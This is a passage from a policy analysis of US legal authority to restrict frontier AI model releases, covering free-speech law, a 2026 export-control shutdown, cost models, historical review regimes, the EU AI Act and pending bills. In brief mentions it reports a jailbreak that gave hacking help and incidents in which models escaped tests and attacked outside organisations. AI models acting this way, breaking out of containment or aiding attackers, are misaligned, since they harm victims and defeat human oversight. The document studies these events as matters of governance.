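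In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but added that judges should consider what the code does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the court accepted that a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs was partly expression. It still upheld an order against posting it online, because the order was aimed at what the program did.

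### Algorithms, weights and answers

Courts might treat the parts of a frontier model differently. Mark and Scher (*Governing AI R&D*, 2025) think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train and run a model, because people write, read and discuss them, as Bernstein's colleagues would have discussed Snuffle. They think it probably does not protect the weights, because nobody debates trillions of parameters individually, and they instruct a machine rather than convey anything to a reader.

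Mark and Scher expect courts to protect a model's answers as the speech of the person using it, without giving the model rights of its own. They rely partly on the rights of listeners, because the Supreme Court has protected Americans' right to receive even foreign propaganda. Peter Salib, a law professor whom they cite, argues that AI outputs are not protected speech. A user may have little control over what a model writes, which weakens the claim that the words are the user's. Mark and Scher reply that a person using an unpredictable tool is still speaking.

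If courts are most likely to protect a model's answers, the strongest speech claim against the June letter belonged to users, because answers were all that Fable 5's customers received. The government could reply that it had not stopped any American from reading them. A claim by a German engineer living in San Francisco would be harder to answer, since the letter explicitly covered people in her category and foreigners living in the United States have free speech rights.

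The same reasoning gives a developer of open weights a weaker case, even though that developer is the one trying to publish something. A judge might disagree, because researchers study weights and write papers about them, and a company that posts weights with its training code is sharing a method as well as a product.

### Dangerous technical information

The government's closest precedent for suppressing technical information is *United States v. Progressive* (1979). The magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which its author had pieced together largely from public sources. In March 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin forbade publication, reasoning that a nuclear war could destroy everything, including free speech. In September, after a newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information, the government dropped the case before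 any higher court had ruled on it.

An official who cited the case to justify restricting an AI model would have two problems. First, the judge relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which treats nuclear weapon designs as secret from the moment anyone thinks of them and lets the government ask a court to stop disclosure. Congress has passed no similar law for AI. Second, the destructive power of a hydrogen bomb was beyond dispute, but the government has published no technical evidence about the Fable 5 jailbreak. The outcome of the case also helps developers, because silencing the magazine became pointless once the information was available elsewhere. Anthropic could make the same argument about capabilities that Kimi K2.7 already had.

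### The government's best reply

The government would do better to argue that the letter was a response to the tool's ability to break into computers, which would have worried officials whatever the tool wrote about politics or religion. A court that accepted this would apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a restriction serves an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. Mark and Scher cite cases in which courts upheld limits on software for this kind of reason, including the prosecution of an engineer for illegally exporting software that simulated a nuclear reactor.

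The government might win even under a stricter test. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let Congress ban an aid group from teaching peaceful dispute resolution to designated terrorist organisations. The justices accepted that this help could free up resources for violence, and they didn't require proof that an attack was coming. The government would find it easier to justify restricting a model that gives hackers real assistance than banning that teaching.

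This is a good defence of a narrow restriction, but it is less convincing for the June letter, which covered every use of both models, including harmless ones, because of a jailbreak that affected one kind of request. The letter also had few of the safeguards that courts require when officials license speech. Mark and Scher list clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify refusal. Lutnick published no standards, the department could take 90 days to decide on a licence, Congress had ruled out ordinary judicial review, and Anthropic had to satisfy the department that its filter worked. Courts relax some of these requirements for permit systems that ignore the content of speech, but they still expect standards that a judge can check.

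Mark and Scher think a well-designed approval system for AI models would probably survive a First Amendment challenge, but they say Congress would have to create it. On that view, the letter's main weakness was that officials had improvised a permit for one company. A judge who doubted that models are speech would not reach that First Amendment question.

A developer could also claim retaliation, which doesn't require a court to decide whether code is speech. Judge Lin's August ruling against the Pentagon shows what evidence can help. She called the government's record "slim" in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). She also relied on what officials had said about Anthropic's public criticism, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. In the Fable 5 case,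 the government at least had a report of a real jailbreak, which makes it harder to prove that its motive was punishment.

### Eighteen days against the court calendar

Judges can rule quickly when they have to, but most interim rulings would have come too late in June 2026. The table measures the time in court cases from the day of filing.

| Event | Days |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 limited preview | 13 |
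| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 18 |
| TikTok v. Trump (2020), to an interim order | 9 |
| WeChat users v. Trump (2020), to an interim order | 29 |
| Xiaomi v. Defense Department (2021), to an interim order | 42 |
| Changji Esquel v. Raimondo (2021), to the opinion refusing one | About 120 |
| Anthropic v. Department of War (2026), to final judgment | 171 |

TikTok got its ruling in nine days, hours before the ban was due to start, because the government had announced the start date in advance. Lutnick's letter, by contrast, took effect at once. The WeChat case is encouraging for customers, since users of the Chinese messaging app sued without the company and won on free speech grounds. But all four successful challengers in the table, including Anthropic, challenged restrictions outside the Export Control Reform Act. Changji Esquel, the only challenger in the table to contest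 a decision under that Act, lost.

The Washington court's local rules let a party that shows urgency ask the court to hold an injunction hearing within 21 days. If Anthropic had filed on Monday 15 June, the 21 days would have ended on 6 July, six days after Lutnick lifted the controls. Legion's 21 days would have ended on 14 July if it had asked for an injunction on the day it sued. If OpenAI had sued when its preview began on 26 June, it would have had a hearing by 17 July, eight days after the general release. OpenAI also had no written order for a judge to suspend, and would first have had to prove that the White House's request was coercive. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order within a day, but might hesitate to block a national security decision that nobody had yet explained.

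Suppose a shutdown costs a developer $10 million a day, and the developer expects to negotiate an end to it in 18 days, losing $180 million. If it sues on the third day, it gets a ruling on the 24th. If officials keep negotiating after it sues, the model is back before the ruling and the suit gains nothing. If they stop, the developer might have a 30 percent chance of winning on the 24th day, having lost $240 million, and a 70 percent chance of a 60-day shutdown costing $600 million. Its average loss would then be $492 million, which is $312 million more than if it had only negotiated.

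Suing becomes the better choice when there is little to negotiate. If the company expects the shutdown to last 120 days unless it wins in court, it will lose $1.2 billion by waiting. With the same 30 percent chance of winning on the 24th day, suing cuts the average loss to $912 million. This fits Anthropic's behaviour. It sued the Pentagon on 9 March (Beck, 2026, *Anthropic Sues Defense Department Over Supply Chain Risk Designation*), six days after a designation with no end date and after contract talks had failed. In June, by contrast, officials were talking to the company every day.

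A developer's win in court would also benefit its competitors. A ruling that hosted access is not an export would protect OpenAI and Google as much as Anthropic, but only Anthropic would have lost the goodwill of the officials reviewing its next model. And Lutnick could have responded to a loss with a new letter citing a different rule. Customers and trade associations have less to lose, so the next challenge may well come from them too.

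### Questions from Congress

Members of Congress acted faster than the courts. On 18 June, six days after the shutdown, Representative Sam Liccardo and three colleagues sent Lutnick questions about his legal authority. But individual members can't compel an answer, and Kessler's later reply did not make the government's evidence public.

Congress also gets less warning of an order sent by letter to one company than of a new regulation. The president must notify a Senate and a House committee before changing the export regulations and explain the proposed changes, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §4821*. This duty doesn't apply to the letter because it doesn't change the regulations. Congress can normally cancel a new agency rule by passing a resolution under the Congressional Review Act, but that law excludes rules aimed at particular parties.

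Congressional committees can issue subpoenas, and Democrats will control the committees in both chambers from January 2027. They won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The incoming majorities have said they will examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents, how federal agencies use AI for surveillance, and the White House's ties to the industry.

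Their most specific promises concern the chipmaker Nvidia and the administration's approval of chip sales to China. House Democrats have also opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia holdings associated with Lutnick's family influenced his decisions. Neither matter concerns Fable 5, but both involve the same Secretary and export control powers. A committee already demanding records of chip licences could easily ask for the evaluation behind the June letter.

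It is less clear who in Congress would ask. Hakeem Jeffries, the expected House speaker, had not ruled out a special panel on AI as of October, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their jurisdictions. Senate Democrats kept Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI. A new bipartisan House caucus plans to assess the causes of AI incidents quickly and advise Congress on its response, Lau and colleagues report, but a caucus has no subpoena power.

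Congressional investigators may get more from the companies than from the administration. The House subpoenaed Donald McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019, and he didn't testify until June 2021. OpenAI would find it much harder to hold out that long, and it knows whether Lutnick called Altman about GPT-5.6 and what he said. A company might welcome a subpoena, because it could then hand over awkward records without appearing to volunteer them. Committee members can read classified documents and question officials in closed session, so the secrecy of the testing framework needn't stop them.

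The new Democratic majorities will find it harder to change the law alone, because Trump can veto a bill limiting his officials' powers. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators if all 100 voted, 11 more than the Democrats will have.

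## Whether the missing consequences are a gap

Suppose government testers report that OpenAI's next model can break into a bank's network without human help. Executive Order 14409 doesn't require any response. Officials may set the report aside, and OpenAI may launch on schedule. But the report could lead to a phone call from the White House, an export control letter like the one that took Fable 5 offline, or a ban on using the model in defence work. OpenAI can't tell from the order which to expect.

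Companies mostly complain that a finding could lead to almost any consequence, while safety advocates complain that it doesn't have to lead to any. Resolving one complaint doesn't necessarily resolve the other. A limit on how long officials may hold up a model would help companies plan, but it wouldn't require anyone to stop a dangerous one. A duty to stop dangerous models would do little to reassure companies unless it came with limits.

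### Planning a launch

A developer reserves computing power and signs up customers well before a launch, so it needs some idea of how a bad test result would affect the launch date. In late July, eight weeks after Trump signed the order, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) described "weeks of uncertainty" about the review process, the definition of a frontier model, and whether taking part was voluntary. The White House kept the finished framework secret, so any answers it contains are available only to the companies that saw it.

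The order also does not specify how long trusted partners may have a model to themselves. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, an essay from June, points out that the government and a developer could restrict a model to those partners indefinitely. A company that enters the process therefore can't promise its other customers a release date.

The usual reply is that officials need flexibility because they know little about what the next model will do. Amodei argues similarly in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that rules written in 2023 or 2024 could easily have created pointless paperwork while missing the worst risks. A hypothetical 2024 rule that halted any model able to write a working exploit would, by June 2026, have covered Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that could reproduce the Fable 5 exploit in Anthropic's tests.

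Definitions are hard to settle even for familiar problems. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents. Four years later, the definition of a reportable incident was still unsettled, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology.

These are good reasons not to fix the remedy in advance, but they don't justify leaving out the procedure. Even if officials are unsure what a model will be able to do next year, they can announce who will decide, how many days that person has, and where a company can object.

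### A developer decides whether to submit

Critics also worry that developers will avoid a review that might be used against them. Others expect the uncertainty to encourage participation, because a company that doesn't know what would happen if it stayed out will take part to be safe. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, assumed this and predicted participation by any laboratory that "know[s] what is good for" it. Which effect is stronger depends on what the developer expects to happen if it takes part and if it stays out.

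Suppose a developer is about to launch a hosted model, with the same invented costs as in the earlier example of a requested delay. Each day of delay before launch costs $5 million, and a 60-day shutdown after launch costs $600 million. Submitting the model delays the launch by ten days, which costs $50 million.

The developer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the review will lead officials to hold the model for another 42 days, which would cost $210 million. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, reports that Amodei called a delay of that length to the training of Anthropic's next model "substantial", since American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The developer puts the chance of a later shutdown at 5 percent if it submits and 15 percent if it doesn't.

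Submitting then costs $122 million on average: $50 million for the review, $42 million for the possible hold (20 percent of $210 million) and $30 million for the possible shutdown (5 percent of $600 million). Staying out costs $90 million (15 percent of $600 million), so the developer stays out. The table shows different terms for the same model.

| What the developer believes | Average cost of submitting | Average cost of staying out | Choice |
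|---|---|---|---|
| Officials have stated no terms | $122m | $90m | Stay out |
| Officials cap a hold at 14 days and will reopen a cleared case only on new evidence, so a later shutdown is 1% likely | $70m | $90m | Submit |
| Officials have stated no terms but hint that they will target models they haven't seen, so a shutdown is 25% likely for those that stay out | $122m | $150m | Submit |
| Officials may use what they learn in the review to justify a shutdown, so it is 15% likely either way | $182m | $90m | Stay out |
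| The developer will publish open weights, so nobody can shut the model down later | $92m | $0 | Stay out |

Clear terms and a veiled threat both persuade the developer to submit, but clear terms cost the company much less. Under a threat with no stated terms, the review and the possible hold together cost $92 million, so submitting pays only if it cuts the chance of a $600 million shutdown by more than about 15 percentage points. A general fear of the government isn't enough, because it gives the developer no reason to think submitting would reduce that chance.

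The Fable 5 shutdown is weak support for deterrence through uncertainty. Anthropic had let government testers examine the model before launch, and the model was shut down anyway. Another developer could reasonably conclude that a shutdown was more likely than it had thought, whether or not it took part in testing.

Despite the prediction that developers would leave government testing, no major American developer is known to have done so since June, and Google was giving officials early access in September. The invented figures leave out some reasons to stay, including the value of free expert testing, which companies had accepted before the order existed. They also leave out any harm to the public, which might far exceed the $32 million a developer saves by staying out.

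### Favouritism and the phrase "de facto licensing"

Officials who don't have to explain their decisions can help friends and hurt enemies. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, imagines the administration secretly naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out its Democratic counterpart. He also imagines a president holding back one company's model while letting through a model from a competitor his family has invested in. Conner offers these as possibilities and has no evidence that either has happened. He takes them seriously because of the administration's record, including its fight with Anthropic over military use.

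The text of the order gives some support to the worry. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the provision on designating covered frontier models gives the White House chief of staff a specific role. CSIS thinks this suggests that politics may take priority over technical expertise.

The Just Security essay focuses more on favours than punishment. It argues that companies confident of their access to the White House may prefer official discretion to a comprehensive law, because they can shape how officials use that discretion. The day after the signing, the law firm A&O Shearman advised companies to position themselves to be selected as trusted partners. Small developers are much less likely to get a meeting with the officials who choose the partners.

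Opponents of a consequences clause answer that it would create the power critics fear. If the order imposed a 60-day wait on covered models with an unresolved finding, officials would be running a permit system, which section 3(c) of the order disclaims. David Sacks raised a version of this objection in May, and several critics think voluntary review has already turned into licensing.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote in his June essay for the Foundation for American Innovation that the order had really created an "involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". He saw confirmation in the Fable 5 shutdown and in the limits on GPT-5.6, which OpenAI launched the day he published. Ball had an interest in the subject because he had just taken a job at OpenAI (Page, 2026, *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI*). But he says he made the same argument when Trump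 signed the order, before officials had restricted either model.

Conner, who is on the other side of politics, reaches the same conclusion. He concedes that no single step created a licensing regime, but he thinks the steps together amount to one, because officials set the standard, choose who gets a model early and decide when the public may have it.

Aalok Mehta and Lauryn Williams of CSIS read the order in the opposite way in early June. They called the provisions on sharing models "purely voluntary" and doubted that they would change how developers dealt with the government, since most large developers had already agreed to testing. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, took a position in between. It argued that the order ruled out an "FDA for AI" but also called for a benchmark of dangerous capability, which any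 workable licensing law would need.

Mehta and Williams were right about the order, even though they wrote before the Commerce Department's letter of 12 June. Officials pressured Anthropic through export law and OpenAI through a White House request. Section 3 was not the legal basis for either action, and officials could have taken both without it.

Ball and Conner are right that OpenAI behaved in June like a company that needed permission. Their phrase fits the months since then less well. Licensing applies to everyone in a category, and there is no public evidence that officials have delayed or limited another American company's release to customers since GPT-5.6. The phrase also makes the arrangement sound more orderly than it is. A drug company with Food and Drug Administration approval has a document it can rely on, and the agency must follow a procedure to revoke it. Anthropic had neither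 protection when it lost Fable 5 three days after launch.

For a company, this is in some ways worse than a licence, and the remedy proposed by Conner, one of the harshest critics of licensing by stealth, reflects that. He accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He wants Congress to consider writing into law a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

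### Customers and unwilling developers

Fable 5's customers had no warning before they lost the model. A written rule might not have given them any, because announcing two weeks ahead that a model will go offline over a jailbreak also gives attackers two weeks to look for the jailbreak. But customers could learn in advance from a published rule which models officials might suspend and for how long. A bank could then keep a second supplier, or test whether its software works with an older model. Anthropic's older models stayed online in June, so customers who had prepared to switch could have done so that night.

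The other half of the problem is a dangerous model from a developer that won't cooperate. Suppose the developer declines review, ignores a request to wait, and sells only to Americans who use the model in the United States. Officials would have only untested powers to stop those sales, so the model would probably go on sale on schedule.

Trump could not have solved this by adding a clause to the order, because a president can't give himself a power over private companies that neither Congress nor the Constitution has given him. Just Security predicted that courts would immediately block any permit system without a plausible basis in statute. Nobody has tested that prediction, because the administration never issued a permit rule.

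Only Congress can create a general power to stop a model's release in the United States. That is the best reply to people who blame the order for letting dangerous models through, but it excuses only some of the order's omissions. A president can tell his own agencies how to use the powers they already have. Without a new law, Trump could have named the official who makes a finding, required the Commerce Department to consult that official before acting, and set a deadline for giving the company reasons.

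### What the companies want

Before the June shutdown, OpenAI and Anthropic had both asked for a uniform, compulsory process. They disagree about what should happen when a model does badly.

On the day Trump signed the order, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed that CAISI evaluate the most capable models before public release. CAISI would recommend changes but could not "approve or block deployments". The developer would publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the company could release the model without penalty. Avoiding evaluation would have a consequence, because federal agencies would be barred from using unevaluated frontier systems on their own devices.

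Khan objects that such an evaluator is closer to an adviser than a gatekeeper. Publicity and later lawsuits may be enough for most harms, she argues, but they can't undo a catastrophe. The deadline rule also weakens the system most when CAISI is busiest. She would prefer either enough money to finish every evaluation or a limited extension when the testers run late. Her comment on the blueprint's vague liability clause, that "Detection without a defined consequence does not bind," applies equally to the executive order.

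Anthropic published its proposal eight days after OpenAI's and two days before the Commerce Department's letter. Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft and asked for compulsory testing by a qualified third party. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse a release that posed unacceptable risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that speeds up the other dangers. Amodei also asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The government then reversed the release of Anthropic's model without any of the protections he had requested.

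Amodei had wanted compulsory tests for some time. In November 2024 he told a government safety summit that nothing verified whether companies were following their own safety plans, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Mandatory Safety Tests Needed for AI Models* (2024). He also warned that the testing requirements would need to stay flexible.

OpenAI moved closer to this position in September, when Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, called for mandatory national requirements and shared standards on when development should slow down or stop (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). He urged Congress to act before it adjourned, but didn't explain who would order a stop. By his account, OpenAI currently makes that decision itself under its own safety policy.

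Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on AI systems that improve AI, and control over the pace of progress. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would run the tests, which would be "rigorous" and "mandatory". According to WPXI, Amodei also proposed blocking the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". The risk assessments would cover models that companies use only internally. Scripps News noted that this and the mandatory tests go further than the accord he signed at the White House in September.

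Apart from any safety benefit, such a law would let both companies plan their launches and stop wondering whether officials were treating a competitor better. Compulsory testing also costs a company with billions in revenue relatively little. Khan warns that it could act as a tollbooth for start-ups as they reach the frontier, depending on where Congress sets the threshold and who pays. Lehane's answer is to apply the rules only to a handful of well-resourced laboratories.

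Ball has long wanted regulation to avoid decisions about individual models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argued that the law should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. In his June 2026 essay, according to a summary by SmarterX, Ball proposed that government-certified auditors check each laboratory against its own published safety framework. Officials would then have less reason to rule on each launch. But an auditor who found a serious failure the week before a launch would still need to know whether anyone could stop the launch.

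Some members of Congress want to go much further than any of these proposals. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, responded to Amodei's essay by promoting a bill he wrote with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*). Stanton (2026) thinks the incoming Democratic majorities could improve the chances of legislation (*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

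### The NSA and cryptography papers, from 1981

American officials have run voluntary reviews of dangerous knowledge before. In the late 1970s, university researchers began publishing work on cryptography, which the NSA had long treated as its own field. The government had some compulsory powers, including secrecy orders on patent applications. In 1978 it imposed one on George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin who had designed an encryption device, but withdrew it after protests.

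The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, wanted a say before researchers published. In February 1981, a study group convened by the American Council on Education, a universities' association, recommended a voluntary system. Authors could send papers to the NSA before publication, and the agency could ask them to make changes or not to publish. An author who disagreed could appeal to an advisory committee, and could publish regardless. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought even voluntary review would damage research.

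Many authors took part, and the NSA objected to only a small share of the papers it saw. This is evidence against the claim that people will avoid a review with no stated penalties. But the terms were clearer than those of the 2026 order, because authors knew they could reject an objection. A month's delay also matters far less for an academic paper than for a frontier model.

The system relied on pressure as well as goodwill. In January 1982 Inman, by then deputy director of the CIA, warned scientists that Congress might impose something stricter if they didn't cooperate. OpenAI faced the same mixture of request and background threat in June 2026, but Inman made his warning in public and pointed to legislation, which scientists could oppose.

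Voluntary review also failed once a copy leaked. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper on fast encryption software by its researcher Ralph Merkle, and Xerox agreed. But John Gilmore, a programmer and privacy activist, obtained a copy and posted it online, and the agency could do nothing effective in response. Officials would be in the same position if a model's weights leaked.

### The biosecurity board and H5N1, 2011–12

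The H5N1 case is closer to the problem in the executive order, because reviewers found a serious danger and nobody had decided beforehand what would happen if they did. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. The US National Institutes of Health had helped fund both projects. The government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to examine the papers before *Science* and *Nature* published them.

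In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board could only advise, but the journals waited, and in January the researchers announced a pause in this kind of work. However, the recommendation depended on giving the full details to scientists and health officials who needed them, and the government had no workable system for that.

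The board met again at the end of March 2012 to consider revised versions. It unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and supported Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The two papers appeared in May and June. The argument had delayed them by about five months even though everyone involved was cooperating. That would be a very long time for an AI developer, since even 90 days is longer than a whole product cycle, according to the LessWrong post on the executive order.

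Flexibility helped because it let the board change its advice after seeing revised papers and hearing more about the benefits for monitoring the virus. An automatic ban on publication would have made that harder. But the lack of a prepared next step wasted time, because the board recommended a remedy that the government then found it could not carry out.

The Dutch government also used an older law, much as the Commerce Department did with Fable 5. Officials told Fouchier that sending his manuscript to an American journal was an export that required a licence. He applied under protest and received one in April 2012. A Dutch court later agreed that he had needed it, but an appeals court set that ruling aside on procedural grounds in 2015, three years after the paper came out.

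On 29 March 2012, as the board was meeting, the US government published a policy for similar research. Agencies had to look for dangerous experiments in the work they funded and agree on ways to reduce the risk. If that wasn't enough, they could consider asking researchers to leave out details, classifying the research, or refusing or ending its funding. The policy left officials free to choose among these options, but researchers could read the list before they applied for a grant. The threat to funding was credible because the government was paying for the experiments, but it doesn't pay to train commercial frontier models.

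## Laws and bills that say what follows a finding

In the European Union, a developer can sell a powerful AI model without asking permission, but a law lists what regulators may do if they decide the model is too dangerous. The United States has no such law. Between July and November 2026, members of the House introduced three bills that would create one, and senators were negotiating a fourth.

### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

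The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties for general-purpose models on developers of models with "systemic risk", which roughly means that the models' capabilities could cause serious harm across the Union. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations carries this risk. These developers must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

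Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model if a company's documents don't settle whether the company complies, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page. The Office may also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It must first consult a board of member states' representatives. The Commission can then request access to the model and fine a company that refuses, whereas CAISI in the United States tests only what companies agree to hand over. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows evaluators to ask for the model's weights and for every level of access that the developer's own staff have. Evaluators can also make the developer turn off logs that would reveal what they were testing.

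Under Article 93, the Commission may request three kinds of measure, as the European Commission's *Article 93* page sets out:

- steps to comply with the Act's basic duties, such as keeping technical documentation
- mitigation, if an Article 92 evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk
- restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it from the market or recalling it

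The AI Office can talk to the company before the Commission requests anything. If the company offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. The Commission can reopen proceedings if the company does not do what it offered. Anthropic's promises to Commerce Secretary Lutnick in June had no comparable legal status.

The European Commission's *Article 101* page says a company that ignores a "request" under Article 93 can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. A developer willing to risk the fine could keep the model on sale in the meantime, because these articles don't let officials switch off a server themselves.

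The Commission can also act faster by ordering urgent interim measures before it opens a case, including keeping a model off the market. The procedural rules that allow this took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page. The Commission can use them only if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and evidence that appears at first sight to show a breach of the Act. A dangerous test result alone would not be enough, but a developer that planned to release a model without dealing with the danger would probably be breaching its duty to reduce systemic risks.

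A developer might challenge the legal basis for these interim orders. The orders appear in rules that the Commission wrote for itself, but the Act authorised it to write only "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for cases that may end in a fine, along with arrangements for evaluations. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model. No court is known to have decided the point. EU courts can review every decision the Commission takes under the Act, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* page, and can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. A decision stays in force during a challenge unless a judge suspends it.

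### First requests to companies

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as the 29th. One set covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

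In October the Commission also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had got out of tests and attacked other organisations. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Some argue that it applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official answered that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico, in *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, expects this broad reading to lead to legal battles.

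The outcome will also affect findings made before a model's release. If the Act doesn't cover a model until somebody can buy it, the Commission will struggle to justify an order that keeps the model off the market.

The European Commission could open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or delay them to January, according to Bloomberg's sources, as reported in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. The Commission said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. It is not publicly known to have evaluated a model under Article 92 or requested a measure under Article 93. Opening a case would also be politically difficult, because Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

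Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, has said a company that calls its own system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The Act leaves more to judgment, and it sets no deadline for the Commission to finish an evaluation or choose a measure. A developer under investigation can therefore plan its launch little better than one waiting for the White House to decide.

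Britain's AISI cannot require a developer to hand over a model, change it or delay its release.

### State laws

California and New York have laws on frontier developers, but neither gives officials an express power to stop a release. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027 and imposes similar duties. The version its legislature passed in 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban. California's legislature passed a comparable ban in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

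A state attorney general could still use general consumer protection law to ask a judge to stop a release. None is known to have tried this with a frontier model.

Congress may also limit what states can do. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) found that a House draft from June could override three state laws on frontier developers for three years, without affecting laws of general application.

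### The American AI Security Act

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. The bill would make the review in Executive Order 14409 compulsory and attach a consequence to it. According to a November MeriTalk report, developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model, and information about its training, safety tests and planned release, before launching it or deploying a substantially modified version. The NSA would look for the cyber capabilities that the order covers and also for capabilities that could help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

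The NSA would have 30 days and could take 30 more. The developer could generally deploy the model only if it carried out the agency's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy anyway.

This would be a licensing regime in substance. The NSA would issue recommendations instead of permits, but a developer that rejected them would generally have no lawful way to launch. The regime would be milder than drug licensing because the NSA, unlike a drug regulator, couldn't block a model by doing nothing.

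Gottheimer argues that private testers can help but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. This is a good argument for government testing of classified threats but a weaker one for making the NSA's recommendations binding, because deciding how much risk is acceptable also requires judging the benefits of a release, and an intelligence agency has no particular skill at that.

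The default to release has the weakness Khan saw in OpenAI's proposal, because it would let the least examined models through when the NSA was busiest. The agency might also protect itself by sending a long list of cautious recommendations on the last day. At the $5 million a day assumed earlier, a full 60-day wait would cost a developer $300 million, although a developer that submitted its model early could finish other work during the wait.

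The bill was before the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees in mid-November.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act relies on an emergency power instead of mandatory government review. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

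The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do something on a list that includes helping with a weapon in ways that are not publicly available, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and evading control. The bill excludes information that the public can get elsewhere, unless the source is another foundation model. That exclusion would therefore not cover Anthropic's main defence in June, that rival models could find the same flaws as Fable 5. The company could still argue that help from a downloadable model such as Kimi K2.7 is "publicly available", so Fable 5 adds nothing.

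The Secretary could act in two stages:

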